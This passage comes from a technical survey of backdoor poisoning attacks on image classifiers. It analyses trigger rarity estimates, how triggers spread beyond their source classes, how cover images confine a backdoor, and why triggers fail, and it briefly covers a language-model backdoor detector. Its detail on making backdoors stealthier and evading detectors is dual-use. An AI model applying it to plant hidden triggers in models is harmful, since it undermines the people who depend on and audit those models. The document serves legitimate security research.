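| SIG | Faint waves | 2.72 | 6.05 | about 420 |
| Input-aware | Pattern generated for each image | 5.96 | 10.72 | about 45,000 |
| Composite | Mixture with another image | 17.37 | 17.93 | about 61 million |

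The two triggers that change the image most have the highest κ, but among the rest, κ doesn't consistently rise with the size of the change. The BadNets patch has the smallest norm, but its κ is about seven times that of the Wasserstein trigger. This seems reasonable, because a hard-edged square changes few pixels but looks unlike anything in an ordinary photograph.

The numbers are harder to believe. The source class consists of 5,000 images of cars. If B contains all of them and κ is 400, about 13 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images should be cars that already carry the attacker's patch, though it would be surprising to find even one.

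### Estimating density

Tang and colleagues estimate κ indirectly because no photograph collection is likely to contain enough naturally triggered images to count. The probability of a region is its volume multiplied by the average probability density inside it (how common images are per unit of volume). They therefore estimate a ratio of densities and a ratio of volumes, and multiply the two.

For the densities they use a generative adversarial network. This consists of a generator G, which turns a list of random numbers z into an image, and a second network that tries to tell the generated images from real ones. After training, images from G should be about as varied as real photographs, with common kinds of image appearing often and unusual kinds rarely. The numbers in z come from a normal distribution, so a z near the centre is more probable than one far out. The procedure then has three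 steps:

1. Take an image x and search for the z that makes G produce it. This is called inversion.
2. Use the probability density of z as an estimate of the density of x.
3. Repeat this for 100 images from B and 100 from A(B), and compare the averages.

The densities are too small for a computer to average accurately (Tang and colleagues mention values like 10⁻¹⁰⁰), so they work with logarithms. They observed that z is roughly normally distributed in both groups. If it has mean μ_B and standard deviation σ_B for images in B, and μ_A and σ_A for images in A(B), their estimate of the log of the density ratio is

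½ [ μ_A² / (σ_A² + 1) − μ_B² / (σ_B² + 1) ]

The further the triggered images lie from the centre, the larger the estimate.

The formula leaves out a term in the exact average of a normal density. This term depends on the two standard deviations and cancels only if they are equal. If z has 500 components, with a variance of 1.00 in B and 1.05 in A(B), the missing term is about 6, which is as large as the whole ln κ for BadNets. Getting a probability from a volume also requires every point in the region to count equally, but Tang and colleagues average over images drawn in proportion to their density, so common images count for more.

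Inversion may fail on triggered images. A generator trained on ordinary photographs may be unable to produce a car with a bright square in the corner. The search would then return the z of the closest image the generator can produce, possibly a car without the square, and the estimate would make the triggered image look far more ordinary than it is. This could be one reason why κ for BadNets is so low.

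### Estimating volume

To estimate the volume of B, Tang and colleagues choose a random image in it as the origin and pick 256 directions. Along each direction they search for the region's boundary and call the distance to it the *extent*. They average the extents over the 256 directions and 32 origins, do the same for A(B), and use the ratio of the two averages as the ratio of the volumes.

They cite a method by Arun and Venkatapathi (2020), in *An algorithm for estimating volumes and other integrals in n dimensions*. However, the formula in that paper is

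V = v_n × E[Rⁿ]

where R is the extent in a random direction, E stands for the average over directions, n is the number of dimensions and v_n is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Each extent has to be raised to the nth power *before* averaging. Tang and colleagues average the extents themselves, which would be correct only in one dimension.

Comparing the sizes of regions by their mean extent causes only a modest error in two dimensions. One shape might have an extent of 2 in every direction, and another an extent of 1 in half the directions and 3 in the other half. Both have a mean extent of 2, but their areas are 4π and 5π. In ten dimensions, the uneven shape has about 29 times the volume of the even one. The relevant number of dimensions for a CIFAR-10 image is 3,072, because it has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each.

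The blended trigger shows how far off the result can be, because its true volume ratio is easy to calculate. If the trigger computes αk + (1 − α)x with a strength α of 0.2, the triggered set A(B) is a copy of B shrunk to 80% in every direction. Every extent in B is therefore 1.25 times the corresponding one in A(B), and so is the mean, but the ratio of the volumes is 1.25³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹⁸. Even if the extents in B were only 0.2% longer than those in A(B), the correct formula would add about 6 to ln κ.

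Even with the correct formula, the estimate would have been unreliable. Arun and Venkatapathi tested their method on simple shapes such as cubes and found that its advantage over the standard alternative disappears above about 100 dimensions, because a few very long extents dominate the average. Two papers that measure regions in the space of a network's weights, instead of its inputs, had the same problem. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), the largest radius found dominates the estimate. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) explains that the method is right on average, but that most individual estimates fall well below the true volume because a small sample of directions is unlikely to include the rare, huge values that would correct them.

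*When you can't count, sample! Computable entropies beyond equilibrium from basin volumes* (2022) describes how the corners of a high-dimensional cube become long, thin tentacles that hold most of its volume. In a cube with 3,072 dimensions whose faces are one unit from its centre, a ray from the centre in a random direction leaves the cube after about 15 units, but a typical point inside it is 32 units from the centre. Nearly all of the volume lies in directions that a random ray almost never takes.

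Tang and colleagues also point each of their 256 directions from the origin towards another input, instead of choosing directions at random. This may be a sensible way to measure how far the region extends towards other realistic images, but Arun and Venkatapathi's formula requires directions spread evenly over the whole sphere. A search that finds one boundary in each direction would also miss any part of the region that lies beyond a gap. Arun and Venkatapathi have a version of the formula for regions with gaps, which adds and subtracts the successive boundary crossings.

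### Triggers with zero volume

The ratio of volumes has no finite value for a patch. Every image in A(B) has the same values in the pixels that the patch covers. A three-by-three colour patch fixes 27 of the 3,072 values, so A(B) lies in a slice with 3,045 dimensions, which has no volume in the full space, just as a flat sheet has none in three dimensions. If B has any volume, V(B)/V(A(B)) is therefore infinite, and so is κ when the probability density is smooth.

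For real images the ratio is finite, because each value can take only 256 levels and one can count images instead of measuring volume. Applying the patch turns all the images that differ only under it into one image, and there can be as many as 256²⁷ of them, or about 10⁶⁵. This ratio has little to do with the mean extents that Tang and colleagues compare.

The search finds a finite volume for the triggered set because it does not check whether an image contains the exact patch. It treats an image as part of A(B) if the benign model assigns it to the source class and the backdoored model assigns it to the target class. As the search moves from a car with a patch towards an ordinary photograph, the patch fades and the car turns into the other picture. The search stops when either model assigns the image to a different class. The extent therefore measures how much one can alter a triggered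 image before the backdoor stops working. This is useful because a sticker in the street will never look exactly like the one in the training data, but the measured set is larger than A(B).

The volume estimate probably has little influence on the published values. Even if the mean extent in B were 100 times that in A(B), the difference would add only 4.6 to ln κ, which is 17.93 for the composite attack. Most of that value must come from the generator's estimate of how unusual the triggered images are. The table is best read as a rough ranking of triggers by how unusual they make an image look.

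Pr(B) measures how many inputs a backdoor affects, which κ would not do even if it were known exactly. If an attacker extends a backdoor from one source class to nine equally common ones, and the trigger is equally unusual on all of them, Pr(B) and Pr(A(B)) both become nine times as large and κ stays the same. Estimating Pr(B) requires only a benign counterpart, a count of flipped images in each class and a realistic estimate of how common each class is.

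## How does training decide which classes the trigger works on?

An attacker who poisons images of only one class usually gets a trigger that works on many other classes too, because the network tends to associate the trigger with the target label regardless of what else is in the image. Cover images carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, so predicting the target label from the trigger alone increases the training loss. A network trained on them responds to the trigger mainly when it appears with content from the source class. This makes the backdoor region much smaller, but the trigger still works on some images from other classes.

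Most of the evidence comes from experiments on traffic signs in *Demon in the Variant*, which Di Tang, XiaoFeng Wang and two colleagues first released in 2019. They used GTSRB, a German collection with 43 kinds of sign, 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images. Their network had eight layers, which is small by current standards, and classified 96.4% of the test images correctly without a backdoor.

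### Poisoning a single class

The researchers added a trigger to about 200 images from one source class, or 0.5% of the training set, and labelled them as the target class. They used no cover images. Averaged over five runs, the trigger flipped 99.6% of test images from the source class to the target class. But 54.6% of all triggered test images also received the target label, although 41 of the 43 classes were neither the source nor the target.

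The 54.6% covers every class, including the source and the target, so it isn't strictly an off-source rate. Without those two classes, the rate would still be about 54%, because the source class held only 0.5% of the images and the target is one class of 43.

So although all the poisoned images came from one class, the resulting backdoor was closer to source-agnostic than to source-specific.

### More classes or more images?

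The researchers then repeated the attack with up to ten source classes. The trigger spread further with almost every class they added:

| Source classes | Success on the source classes | Target label over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 54.6% |
| 2 | 99.4% | 69.6% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 78.2% |
| 7 | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 95.8% |

Part of the rise in the last column is automatic, because the column includes images from the source classes. The ten source classes held 27.2% of the training images, so flipping those classes alone would have produced a rate of about 27%. If the test set has a similar mix of signs, a rate of 95.8% means that the trigger also flipped about 94% of images from the other classes, up from about 54%, even though more than 30 classes still had no poisoned images.

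The attack with ten source classes also used 2,000 poisoned images instead of 200, which alone might have caused the wider spread. To separate the two effects, the researchers took 2,000 images from a single class. The rate over all classes was then 67.1%, 12.5 percentage points higher than with 200 images from one class. Taking the same 2,000 images from ten classes instead raised it by another 28.7 points. Even two source classes produced slightly more spread than 2,000 images from one class.

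Variety among the poisoned images probably matters because it leaves the trigger as the only thing they have in common, as when they show ten different signs. If they all show a stop sign, the network could instead learn to associate the new label with the stop sign, or with some combination of the sign and the trigger.

### Triggers without a traffic sign

If the network has learned that the trigger alone means the target label, the trigger should work even when the picture contains no sign. To test this, the researchers put the trigger on random images that belonged to none of the 43 classes and, separately, faded out everything except the trigger in poisoned images. The network with one source class gave at least 98.7% of these images the target label, and the networks with two or more source classes gave it to all of them.

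A network without a backdoor also has to label such images, and it might give most of them the same label. But with 43 classes, that label is unlikely to be the one the attacker chose. The researchers concluded that the backdoored network probably recognises the trigger separately from the sign and uses it as an alternative basis for assigning the target label.

This explanation does not fully explain the results for the network with one source class. The trigger worked on 98.7% of images with no sign, but on only about 54% of signs from the other classes. If the trigger alone were enough to produce the target label, both rates should have been close to 100%.

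### A simple model of the spread

The two rates are easier to reconcile if the trigger has to compete with the rest of the image. Suppose the network gives a clean image x of some class a score that exceeds the target's score by a margin m(x). Suppose also that the trigger adds a fixed amount g to the target's score, whatever the image shows. Ignoring all other labels, the triggered image then flips when

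g > m(x)

Training on poisoned images pushes g above the margins of the source class. If those margins are about 10, training might raise g to 15, which leaves each poisoned image with a loss of only about 0.007. A sign from another class with a margin of 12 will then flip too, even though the attacker never poisoned that class, while a sign with a margin of 18 will keep its label. An image with no sign contains little evidence for any class, so its margin is near zero and the trigger easily flips it.

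The model also explains why a trigger trained on more source classes works on more of the other classes. More images from the same source class raise g only a little, because the network already assigns those images the attacker's label with a small loss. If the attacker adds a source class with margins of 18, training has to raise g to perhaps 23, and the trigger then also works on every other class with smaller margins. After the attacker adds a few such classes, g exceeds nearly every margin.

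Real networks are more complicated than this model, and nobody measured g in these experiments. But the model shows how a trigger can work even on classes that had no poisoned images, because nothing in the training data requires g to stay small.

### Collateral damage in CIFAR-10

*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* reports "collateral damage" that is independent evidence of the same spread. In the paper, Zhen Xiang, David Miller and George Kesidis added a trigger to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images of cars and labelled them as trucks. They tried two faint triggers, one that changed four pixels and one that laid a chessboard pattern over the whole image. They trained 25 networks with each trigger and tested every network on the eight classes that were neither source nor target, which gave 200 rates per trigger.

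In a few of these networks, a class with no poisoned images had a rate above 88.4%, so high that the paper's detection method misidentified it as the source class.

They also trained 25 networks with the chessboard trigger on 100 poisoned images from each of the nine non-target classes. These networks flipped 99.0% of triggered test images from those classes. The attack used 900 poisoned images, slightly fewer than the attacks on cars alone, so this also suggests that the variety of source classes matters more than the number of images.

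In *L-RED*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) later used a larger network, ResNet-18, with one, three or nine source classes. For both triggers they tried, the average success rate on the source classes stayed between 91.1% and 96.6% and did not consistently fall as the number of source classes grew. They suggested that the network may learn the trigger independently of the source classes, and observed that the spread was uneven from class to class.

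Their earlier paper had instead attributed the spread to patterns that other classes share with the source class. That explanation fits the traffic-sign experiments less well, because the trigger still worked on an image with no sign in it, which doesn't resemble the source class at all.

The CIFAR-10 experiment cannot easily separate the two explanations, because cars and trucks look alike. A class that resembles cars probably also resembles trucks, so it would have a small margin over the target class, and a trigger that simply added a fixed amount to the truck score would flip it early. An experiment with a source and a target that look quite different could better show whether the classes that flip are close to the source or to the target. Both explanations may be partly right, since a network can rely mostly on the trigger and still respond more strongly when the rest of the image resembles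 the source class.

*Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) warns that a backdoor can spread beyond its source classes whether the trigger is visible or faint, and concludes that a defence should not assume any particular number of source classes. The networks in all these experiments are now old, but the high off-source rates in *T-Backdoor* (2026) show that the problem persists.

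### Why cover images change what the network learns

Without cover images, the training data cannot distinguish between two rules. Under the *trigger rule*, any image with the trigger belongs to the target class. Under the *source rule*, an image belongs to the target class only if it has both the trigger and content from the source class. The table shows what each rule predicts:

| Image | Label in the training set | Trigger rule | Source rule |
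|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, any class | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Source class, with trigger | Target | Target | Target |
| Another class, with trigger (cover image) | Correct | Target | Correct |

The two rules give the same label to every clean image and every poisoned one. They differ only on triggered images from other classes, which the training set lacks if the attacker uses no cover images. Both rules then have the same training loss, and the results on traffic signs suggest that the network learns something close to the trigger rule, which is simpler because the network needs to detect only one pattern.

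Even a small number of cover images greatly increases the training loss of a network that follows the trigger rule. The usual loss for an image is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If the network follows the trigger rule and gives the target label a probability of 99% on every cover image, the correct label gets at most 1%, so the loss on each of these images is at least 4.6. The loss on a clean image is only 0.01 when the network gives the correct label a probability of 99%.

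If cover images make up 1% of the traffic-sign training set, the roughly 390 cover images add at least 1,800 to the loss, while all 39,209 clean images would add only about 390. Even 39 cover images would add about 180, so training can lower the loss substantially by abandoning the trigger rule.

In the simple model from earlier, adjusting the strength of the trigger is usually not enough to make a backdoor source-specific. To fit both the poisoned and the cover images, g must exceed the margins of the source class but stay below those of the cover images' classes. A fixed g can do both only if the source class happens to have the smallest margins. Otherwise, the trigger's effect has to depend on what else is in the image.

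A neural network can make a trigger work only on the source class with a single unit whose output is max(0, a + b − 1), where a is 1 if the trigger is present, b is 1 if content from the source class is present, and each is 0 otherwise. The output is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. A real network would spread this calculation over many units and get only approximate values for a and b.

The two rules also produce different patterns in the network's feature space, and several detectors that find source-agnostic backdoors miss source-specific ones.

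### How many cover images it takes

The authors of *Demon in the Variant* tested how many cover images were necessary. They kept the poisoned images from the source class at 2% of the training set, or about 780 images, and varied the share of cover images from 0.1% to 1%:

| Cover images | Approximate number | Success on the source class | Off-source rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 39 | 97.0% | 12.1% |
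| 0.2% | 78 | 96.9% | 8.5% |
| 0.4% | 157 | 98.0% | 6.0% |
| 0.6% | 235 | 97.0% | 4.8% |
| 0.8% | 314 | 97.2% | 4.7% |
| 1.0% | 392 | 98.0% | 4.7% |

The first few cover images had by far the largest effect. The experiment has no result for 780 poisoned images without cover images, but about 60% is a reasonable guess, since the rate over all classes in earlier results was 54.6% with 200 poisoned images from one class and 67.1% with 2,000. If so, the first 39 cover images cut the off-source rate from about 60% to 12.1%, even though the training set held 20 poisoned images for each cover image. Ten times as many cover images reduced it only to 4.7%, and the rate hardly changed after 0.6%.

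Accuracy on clean images stayed between 96.0% and 96.9% throughout, similar to that of the network with no backdoor. This is expected, since the trigger rule and the source rule agree on clean images. A tester with only clean images therefore could not tell which rule the network had learned.

### Were the other classes protected too?

A third rule also fits a training set with cover images. Under this *exception rule*, an image with the trigger gets the target label unless it comes from a class that supplied cover images. If a network learned this rule, the trigger would work on every class that supplied no cover images.

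Separate off-source rates for classes with and without cover images would make the two possibilities easy to tell apart. The researchers report only an average over both groups and do not state how many classes supplied cover images in this experiment. They used two such classes in another experiment on the same traffic signs. For CIFAR-10, they took 1,500 cover images from three classes, which left five classes that were neither source nor target and had no cover images.

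If the traffic-sign experiment also took its cover images from two classes, its low average off-source rate is strong evidence against the exception rule. Of the 41 classes that were neither source nor target, 39 would have had no cover images. Under the exception rule, the trigger would still have flipped about 60% of the images in those 39 classes, making the average about 57%. The measured average was 12.1% with the smallest number of cover images. Even if the two covered classes had no flips, the rate for the other 39 would have been below 13%, and it would have fallen to about 5% with more cover images.

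Assuming classes of equal size, the exception rule could explain the 12.1% only if more than 30 of the 41 classes had supplied cover images. The 39 images could have come from that many classes, but that would be very different from the authors' other experiments. It therefore seems likely that cover images from a few classes protected most of the others too, because they trained the network to detect content from the source class.

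An average of 5% over 39 classes could still include two classes in which the trigger flips nearly every image. Signs that resemble a source class seem the most likely to be affected. Several GTSRB signs are speed limits that differ only in the number, so a network that detects content from one of them could easily respond to another.

In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis proposed a similar remedy for collateral damage, which was to add the trigger to images from every class except the source and the target, and to train on them with their correct labels. No class's response to the trigger would then be left to chance, but this requires images of every class, which may be hard to collect when there are thousands.

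### The spread that remains

Even with the most cover images, the realised region in the traffic-sign experiment was larger than the intended one. In a test set with 100 images of each of the 43 signs, a success rate of 98.0% on the source class would flip 98 images, and a rate of 4.7% across the 41 classes other than the source and target would flip about 193 more. About two-thirds of the flipped images would then come from classes the attacker wanted to spare, even though the trigger is about 20 times as likely to work on an image from the source class.

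The true spread may be smaller. The researchers included the target class in their rates over all classes, and they may have done the same here. If so, the 100 images of the target class would make up about half of the 197 images outside the source class with the target label. The other 97 would be the images that flipped, giving a true off-source rate of about 2.4%. The realised region would still be about twice the size of the intended one.

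Cover images only slightly reduced the attack's success rate on the source class in this experiment, to between 96.3% and 98.0% at every level of cover images, compared with 98.6% to 99.6% in the experiments without them. The reduction may be larger for other attacks. *CASSOCK* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off in which existing source-specific attacks succeed less often on the source class when their off-source rate is kept low.

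A backdoor's success rate also depends on the trigger. *Demon in the Variant* reports a further test of four triggers, with 2% poisoned images and 1% cover images, on traffic signs, ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, and faces of 647,608 people. Three of the triggers succeeded on 96.5% to 99.3% of source-class images in all three datasets, but the fourth succeeded on only 81.4% to 83.8%. These rates are for the source class only, so they don't show how well cover images confine a trigger to that class when there are hundreds of thousands of others.

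## Why does a trigger fail on some inputs it was meant to flip?

A trigger fails on an image when it doesn't raise the target label's score enough to change the prediction. The increase is small if the network trained on too few poisoned images, or if the trigger has been moved, faded or taken from another image. An image needs a larger increase if it is a very clear example of its own class. These causes add up, so if a network has learned its trigger weakly, the trigger will probably fail first on the clearest images.

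### Images that were never in the region

Some triggered images keep their label because they lie outside the intended region, so the trigger hasn't failed on them. These include images of the target class and, less obviously, images that the benign counterpart misclassifies. Suppose the source class is cars, and the benign counterpart correctly classifies 94 of 100 test photographs of cars. The other six are outside the region. If the backdoored network flips 90 of the 100, and those six are among the ten it doesn't flip, the trigger has failed on only four of the 94 images in the region.

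Some of the stop signs that the BadNets sticker failed to flip may be of this kind, since the honestly trained network misclassified about 10% of all signs even without a sticker.

### Too few poisoned images

Tang and colleagues tested one-to-one attacks on CIFAR-10, where the trigger should make the classifier label cars as aeroplanes. They measured how the attacks' success depends on the amount of poisoned data, which they set with a parameter β. In these experiments, β is the ratio of poisoned images to clean images of the source class.

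| Attack | β = 0.1 (500 images) | β = 0.05 (about 250) | β = 0.01 (about 50) | β = 0.005 (about 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.97% | 99.18% | 69.27% | 38.85% |
| SIG | 98.10% | 81.62% | 34.57% | 9.88% |
| Wasserstein | 83.38% | 72.29% | 32.97% | 7.69% |
| Input-aware | 98.09% | 92.58% | 54.37% | 20.13% |
| Composite | 86.69% | 78.18% | 55.09% | 45.92% |
| TSA | 99.85% | 99.21% | 92.83% | 79.07% |

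Cutting the number of images from 500 to 250 lowered BadNets' success rate by less than one percentage point, but cutting it from 50 to 25 lowered the rate by 30 points. Each extra image therefore added about 1.2 points between 25 and 50 images, and about 0.003 points between 250 and 500.

SIG with 500 images did about as well as BadNets with 250, and SIG with 50 did slightly worse than BadNets with 25. SIG is a clean-label attack, which may explain part of the difference.

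A larger change to the image doesn't guarantee a higher success rate. The composite trigger changes the image far more than the others, but it succeeded less often than BadNets until the number of poisoned images fell to 25. Tang and colleagues say several of these attacks are hard to learn because their triggers are complicated. They designed the TSA trigger to be easy for a small separate network to recognise, and it still flipped 79.07% of the source class with about 25 poisoned images. The table doesn't include the spread over repeated training runs, so the smaller differences could be chance, but a fall from 98% to 10% is much too large to be chance.

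*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* describes the same dependence with a curve of the model's response to the trigger against the number of poisoned training images. The researchers put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, relabelled them, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. The number of poisoned images varied slightly between halves, so the researchers could estimate how strongly a model responds to the square after training on k of them, and how much one more adds. The response has to be weak when k is zero, or the model would be compromised without any poisoning, and strong when k is the attacker's full number. It must therefore rise somewhere in between, and an attacker who stops adding poisoned images partway through that rise gets a trigger that works on only part of the intended region.

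### A two-class example

A linear classifier shows which images a weak trigger misses. Suppose it has two labels and computes the score

s(x) = w · x + b

It returns the target label when the score is positive and the other label when it is negative. A clean image x of the other class has a negative score, and its margin m(x) = −s(x) is how far the score lies below zero. If the trigger adds a fixed pattern η to every image, the new score is

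s(x + η) = s(x) + w · η

The trigger raises every image's score by the same amount, g = w · η, and an image flips when g is greater than its margin, m(x). The same condition applies in the simple model of how a trigger spreads to other classes, but here the images with different margins all belong to one class.

For example, suppose an image consists of two numbers. The first, x₁, measures how much the image looks like a car, and the second, x₂, is the brightness of one corner pixel, which is zero in clean images. If the score is −2x₁ + 6x₂, a trigger that sets x₂ to 1 has a gain of 6, and one that sets it to 0.5 has a gain of 3.

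| Photograph | x₁ | Margin | Score with the full trigger | Score at half brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car half hidden by a tree | 1 | 2 | 4 (flips) | 1 (flips) |
| Ordinary car | 2.5 | 5 | 1 (flips) | −2 (stays) |
| Very clear car | 4 | 8 | −2 (stays) | −5 (stays) |

Across a whole class, the success rate is the share of images with margins below the gain g. If the margins follow a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 2, a gain of 6 flips half of the images, a gain of 8 flips 84%, and a gain of 10 flips 98%. Flipping the last few percent takes a relatively large increase in gain because those images have unusually large margins.

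Under the same assumption, we can also estimate the trigger's gain from the BadNets success rates. A rate of 38.85% puts the gain 0.28 standard deviations below the average margin, while the rates with 50, 250 and 500 poisoned images put it 0.50, 2.40 and 3.43 standard deviations above. Each doubling of the poisoned data added between about 0.8 and 1.0 standard deviations. This is only an interpretation of four rates, but it suggests that the trigger's strength grew fairly steadily and that the success rate fell suddenly because so many images have margins near the average.

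In the example's best case, the clean data alone determine the margins, and training raises g until all k poisoned images flip, so g exceeds the largest margin among them. A new car then fails to flip only if it has the largest margin of all k + 1 cars, which has probability 1/(k + 1). The expected success rate is therefore at least 96% with 25 poisoned images, 98% with 50 and 99.8% with 500.

BadNets matches this with 500 images but reaches only 38.85% with 25. The network therefore can't have fitted all 25 images by learning a single gain that works on every car. It has many more weights than that task needs, so it may have memorised some of the images by details that no test image shares, or it may have failed to fit them at all. Its accuracy on the 25 poisoned images would help distinguish these explanations.

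### Triggers that hide part of the image

A patch doesn't have the same gain on every image, even in a linear classifier, because it replaces the pixels beneath it. If those pixels contained evidence for the correct class worth c(x), the patch removes that evidence as well as adding its own gain, and the image flips when

g + c(x) > m(x)

The very clear car in the table has a margin of 8, so a trigger with a gain of 6 doesn't flip its label if the patch covers a piece of sky. The label does flip if the patch covers a wheel worth 3 points, because the margin drops to 5. If the hidden part were worth more than 8, even a benign classifier would give the triggered image the target label, so the image would be outside the region by definition.

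A blended trigger mixes a second picture k into the image x at strength α, which weakens all the evidence in x. With b = 0, the score changes from s(x) to (1 − α)s(x) + αs(k). At α = 0.2, the image flips only if k's score for the target label is more than four times the image's margin.

*Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* found a similar pattern in face classifiers. Images of one person flipped more often than images of another, even with the same object and the same target. A clean network also had a much higher loss on the first person's triggered photographs, and the paper concludes that an object works better when it covers the features that distinguish a person.

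### Which classes and images resist?

Most measurements of resistance to a trigger compare whole classes. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* reports success rates that vary widely, which it attributes to some categories being easier to attack. The average success rate fell from 69.3% to 30.7% (chance would give 5%) when the attacker wanted to flip images from any of 20 categories instead of one. The paper suggests that a small set of poisoned images cannot represent such varied sources. The training images in this attack never contain a visible trigger, so its success rates are low compared with those of BadNets.

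Two papers on clean-label attacks provide evidence that the trigger competes with the rest of the image during training. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) made the poisoned images hard to recognise before adding the trigger. The network's loss on these images without the trigger stayed high throughout training, so it was relying heavily on the trigger to classify them. *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023) tested the strength of the image's own features by distorting every training image with adversarial noise of up to 16 brightness levels. The network still classified clean test images accurately. The paper concludes that real features are very effective and can keep a network from learning a weaker trigger.

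Neither result identifies the individual test images on which a trained trigger fails. *SpecGuard* (2026) comes closer, although it concerns language models. It detects backdoors by checking how often a large model accepts text that a small model has predicted for it. When a trigger fails, the large model behaves normally and its acceptance rate stays high. In the main experiments, only 0.0% to 0.3% of triggered queries had acceptance rates in the normal range. According to the paper, failures should be more common with weak backdoors or ones that fire at random.

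If the linear example carries over to images, the source-class images that resist the trigger should be among those with the largest margins in the benign counterpart. This would be easy to test by ranking the images by that margin. If randomness in training also affected which images flip, the trigger would fail on different images in a second network trained on the same poisoned data.

### A trigger that moves or fades

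In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) tested triggers that differed from the one in the training data. They trained VGG-19 and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 after poisoning a quarter of the training set with a black-and-grey square, three by three pixels, in the bottom right corner. The attack succeeded on every test image when the square was in the same place, but the success rate dropped below 50% when they moved it by two or three pixels.

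Three pixels is less than a tenth of the width of these 32-pixel images, but moving the square that far to the left is enough that it no longer overlaps its old position. They had also shifted the clean images at random before adding the square, which is a common way to make a small training set more varied. The objects therefore appeared in slightly different places during training while the trigger stayed fixed, so nothing in training taught the network to respond to the trigger elsewhere.

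Li and colleagues varied the brightness of the square's grey pixels, which had a value of 128 out of 255 in training. The success rate fell sharply when they made the pixels darker but didn't change when they made them brighter. This matches the linear example, where a darker trigger has a smaller gain and a brighter one has a larger gain.

They then changed whole test images, which a defender could do without knowing the trigger. They either mirrored the image or shrank it by a few pixels and padded it back to its original size, with the shrunken image at a random position.

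| Trigger | Network | Unchanged | Mirrored | Shrunk by 2 pixels | Shrunk by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | VGG-19 | 100% | 1.1% | 22.7% | 1.6% |
| Patch | ResNet-34 | 100% | 0.8% | 14.9% | 1.5% |
| Blended | VGG-19 | 100% | 0.9% | 40.8% | 1.8% |
| Blended | ResNet-34 | 100% | 0.8% | 18.2% | 1.8% |
| Symmetrical, clean-label | VGG-19 | 95.6% | 95.7% | 67.1% | 3.7% |
| Symmetrical, clean-label | ResNet-34 | 98.7% | 98.8% | 24.2% | 4.8% |

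Mirroring barely changed the success rate of the symmetrical trigger, which looks the same when mirrored. The other triggers therefore probably failed because they moved to the opposite corner, not because mirroring disturbed the rest of the image. Mirroring also reduced accuracy on clean images only slightly, from 91.9% to 91.0% for VGG-19 with the patch, although shrinking the images by four pixels reduced it to 87.6%.

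A network can learn to tolerate these changes. When Li and colleagues trained on poisoned images with the trigger in varied positions, the patch worked 100% of the time after every change in the table. So which triggers work depends more on the training data than on the patch itself.

### Objects in front of a camera

Photographing a trigger changes its position, size, angle and lighting all at once. Li and colleagues photographed printed CIFAR-10 images with the patch from near and far. The network trained with the patch always in one corner classified all the photographs correctly, while the one trained on varied patches gave them all the target label. Li and colleagues show only a handful of photographs, too few to measure how often the trigger works.

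In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger test on face recognition. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven everyday objects that served as triggers. They retrained the last layers of three existing face-recognition networks on these photographs, with triggered images making up a quarter of the training data. The success rates below are averages over ten target people.

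| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dots | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |

These rates seem to include photographs of the target person, because the networks also gave the target label to about 10% of images without a trigger, as expected if ten people had equal numbers of photographs. Excluding those photographs would lower the rate for earrings from 69% to about 66%. The 85% on DenseNet is also less impressive than it looks, because that network recognised only 63% of people correctly without a trigger.

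Wenger and colleagues ruled out size as the reason earrings did badly, because the tattoos were about as small. When they edited the images to move the earrings onto the face and retrained the network, the success rate rose from 69% to 99%. Sunglasses worked 99% of the time on the face and 81% off it, while bandanas worked 98% of the time on the face and 72% off it. They also mapped which parts of a photograph influenced the network most, and these were still mainly on the face, even after training with earrings as the trigger.

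The earrings had little effect even though they were in the same place in training and testing, so they failed for a different reason than the patch that Li and colleagues moved from the corner where the network had learned it. One likely reason is that Wenger and colleagues retrained only the last layers. The earlier layers had learned to recognise faces from other photographs, and may have passed on little information about objects beside the head.

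The other six objects worked well despite the changes in angle and lighting, probably because the training data included similar changes. The poisoned photographs came from many settings, and the researchers also flipped, rotated and shifted them during training. When they trained the classifier on images with digitally added sunglasses and bandanas, the triggers worked about as well when people wore real ones.

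Sunglasses and bandanas kept high success rates as triggers when the test photographs were blurred, compressed or made noisy, even when these changes visibly reduced the network's accuracy on clean images. For some smaller objects, both the success rate and the accuracy fell.

In a further test, the network had to recognise 75 people, including the ten volunteers, so poisoned images made up a much smaller share of the training data. White tape then succeeded 68% of the time and coloured dots 85%, while the other four objects stayed at 97% or above. A trigger that worked almost as well as the others with plenty of poisoned data could still fail more often than they did when there was less of it.

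These are old networks and small collections of photographs, but newer work on a different kind of trigger also found a limited tolerance for changes to the input. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026), the trigger is the hardware that runs the model, since different machines can round the same calculation slightly differently. The backdoor still worked after adding noise of up to about 1,000 steps to the input, where a step is the smallest amount by which a stored number can change. Its success rate fell quickly beyond that.

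### A trigger made for another image

With an input-dependent trigger, a pattern that works on one image can fail on another, even when copied exactly. In Nguyen and Tran's attack, a generator network g makes a pattern g(x) for each image x. They call the trigger *non-reusable* if the classifier gives x its correct label when x carries g(x′), the pattern made for a different image x′.

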